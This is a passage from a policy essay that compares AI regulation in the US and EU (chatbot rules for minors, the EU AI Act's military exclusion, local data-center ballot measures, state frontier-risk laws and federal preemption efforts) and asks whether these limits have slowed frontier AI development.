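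All of this follows the health chain closely. People could point to particular children who had been harmed, and civilian prosecutors and courts took charge. California enacted SB 243 within three years of ChatGPT's release, far faster than Congress acted on cigarettes.

The chatbot rules are also much cheaper for the industry to follow, because a company can change the settings for minors, or refuse to serve them, and keep the same underlying model for everyone else. OpenAI supported SB 1119, much as DuPont supported limits on CFCs.

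### The European AI Act and its military exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, works largely like a product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights:

- Some practices are illegal because the risk is unacceptable. Examples are social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons.
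- High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or serves as a safety component in a medical device. Their makers have to manage and document the risks and provide for human oversight before they sell them.
- Chatbots and tools for making deepfakes come with a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI or its products.
- Everything else, such as spam filters, has almost no new obligations.

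National authorities enforce most of these rules. The highest fine, for a banned practice, is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission supervises these developers, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also order them to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot forbid them to train one.

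The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules, which are the largest group, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The European Parliament and the member governments both backed moving the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

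The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. A European army can therefore use software like Maven to choose targets without meeting the duties that a bank will have when it uses software to score loan applicants. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so the act applies if a police force uses the same software to investigate ordinary crime. The developer of a general-purpose model sold on the civilian market must also follow the act's rules, even if an army buys the model.

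American nuclear regulation had much the same gap after 1974, when the new safety regulator took over the power stations but not the weapons plants. In Europe, too, the framing produced a real limit, but it did not cover the armed forces.

### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all 41 as restrictions, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) separated them by type. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have permitted or endorsed them. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

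Five of the approved measures ban all data centers, and another 12 ban most of them or only large ones. Ohio communities passed 11 of these 17 bans. Three measures, all in Maine, impose six-month pauses. Two apply zoning rules, two require voters to approve certain large projects, and one requires financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks. The remaining two only express opposition, which leaves 25 binding limits. A company that cannot get local permission cannot legally build, so these measures do not need large fines to work.

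Some of the limits would apply to the kind of site that advanced AI needs. Bonatesta reports that Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any project that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water daily. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve a data center planned for one particular site if it would cost more than $450 million.

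Opponents of data centers make both environmental and financial arguments. They say the buildings deplete local water, generators pollute the air, and utilities pass the cost of new power plants on to households. American data centers used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026) cites a projection that this will more than double by 2030. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), a Florida organizer says people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also stresses electricity costs and local control. Because many people may have been voting about their bills, the votes are weaker evidence that environmental framing works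 than the results suggest.

In Memphis, Tennessee, residents made a more purely health-based argument and achieved less. Black-led community groups challenged the pollution from gas turbines that had been powering xAI's data center. In July 2025 the county health department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, gave the company a permit for 15 turbines. A health agency was in charge, as the claim predicts, but it let the site operate with conditions on its pollution.

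Statewide limits have been harder to pass. Maine's legislature approved a temporary ban on new data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it. South Dakota chose to let local governments regulate or ban data centers, according to MultiState (2026).

Opposition to data centers led President Trump to defend the industry, as Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. His administration treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security, but nearly every place that held a vote chose limits.

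### Catastrophic risk as a matter of ordinary safety law

Three states have passed laws about catastrophes that the most advanced AI models might cause. The laws cover some of the same harms that worry security officials, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but address them through disclosure and civil fines.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office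 of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). They also removed what would have been the strongest provision, a ban on releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

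Illinois's SB 315 resembles New York's law and takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can tell the state and the public whether a company is keeping its promises, which the company's own report cannot establish.

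None of the three laws lets a state forbid a company from building a model, so they can restrain a developer only indirectly. If a company promises in its framework to stop work when a model reaches some dangerous ability, California can fine the company for breaking that promise. This makes California's law stronger than the White House accord, whose pledges are voluntary. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

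The fines are also small for companies of this size. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 fully covers. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it would be 0.005 percent. The European Commission could fine the same developer $600 million.

Stronger American proposals failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed the much milder SB 53 a year later. Supporters presented both bills as public-safety measures, but SB 53 would cost developers less. As with cigarettes, a safety framing did not overcome opposition from an industry that expected the limit to be expensive.

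### Whether any of these limits slowed frontier development

The chatbot and therapy laws and the European bans limit how AI is used, but give developers no reason to train less capable models. The rules for general-purpose models do affect capable systems directly, but they impose extra duties on larger models rather than capping their size. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model has more paperwork and testing to do, which may delay a release in Europe without changing what the company builds elsewhere.

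Limits on data center sites have a better chance of slowing development, because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) suggests that the opposition could slow America's race for AI supremacy. The delay would depend on how many sites the opposition blocks and how easily companies find others. Suppose the industry's computing capacity would otherwise double in a year, from 10 gigawatts to 20, but local opposition delays a fifth of the new capacity. The industry would end the year with 18 gigawatts and, at the same rate of growth, reach 20 about two months late. If developers moved half of the delayed projects to towns that accept them, the delay would be about one month.

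The November 2026 votes are too recent to have had much effect, and most apply to future projects. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had earlier required public approval for tax incentives to large projects, but a campus for OpenAI and Oracle was already under construction there.

There is no public evidence that any of these rules has slowed the training of a frontier model. SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Days later, the federal government used export law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use. No health or consumer-safety rule had done that to any leading American model. In this one respect the record contradicts the claim, because the harsher limit was a security measure.

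A defender of health framing could argue that the comparison is unfair because the export order was a single abrupt decision, while the state laws apply to every large developer and will last. The state laws may also lead to stricter ones by giving legislators incident reports and audits to act on. For nuclear power, the public hearings of the 1970s led to rules that the industry would not have accepted ten years earlier. For recombinant DNA, however, reassuring reports gave officials reasons to relax the rules.

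### The federal effort to override state laws

The state laws remain in force only if the federal government does not override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

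In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would override state laws. More than 50 Republicans opposed Trump's plans, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). ABC News reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves, but states kept passing laws.

In the December order, Trump cited national security as one reason, describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. OpenAI and Google had made the same argument to the administration that March. Trump also gave reasons unrelated to foreign rivals, arguing that 50 different sets of rules were hard on start-ups and that some state laws would push AI models toward false or ideologically biased answers. Companies would have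 wanted a single, lighter set of rules even without China, so the security argument may have added little to their case.

The order asked for federal legislation that would leave states free to protect children and, for the most part, to make their own decisions about data centers, but it made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Describing a limit as child protection therefore seems to have partly shielded it, even from a president who was arguing that regulation could make the country lose its lead. The exception for child protection may also have been a concession to Congress, where few members want to vote against a child-safety law.
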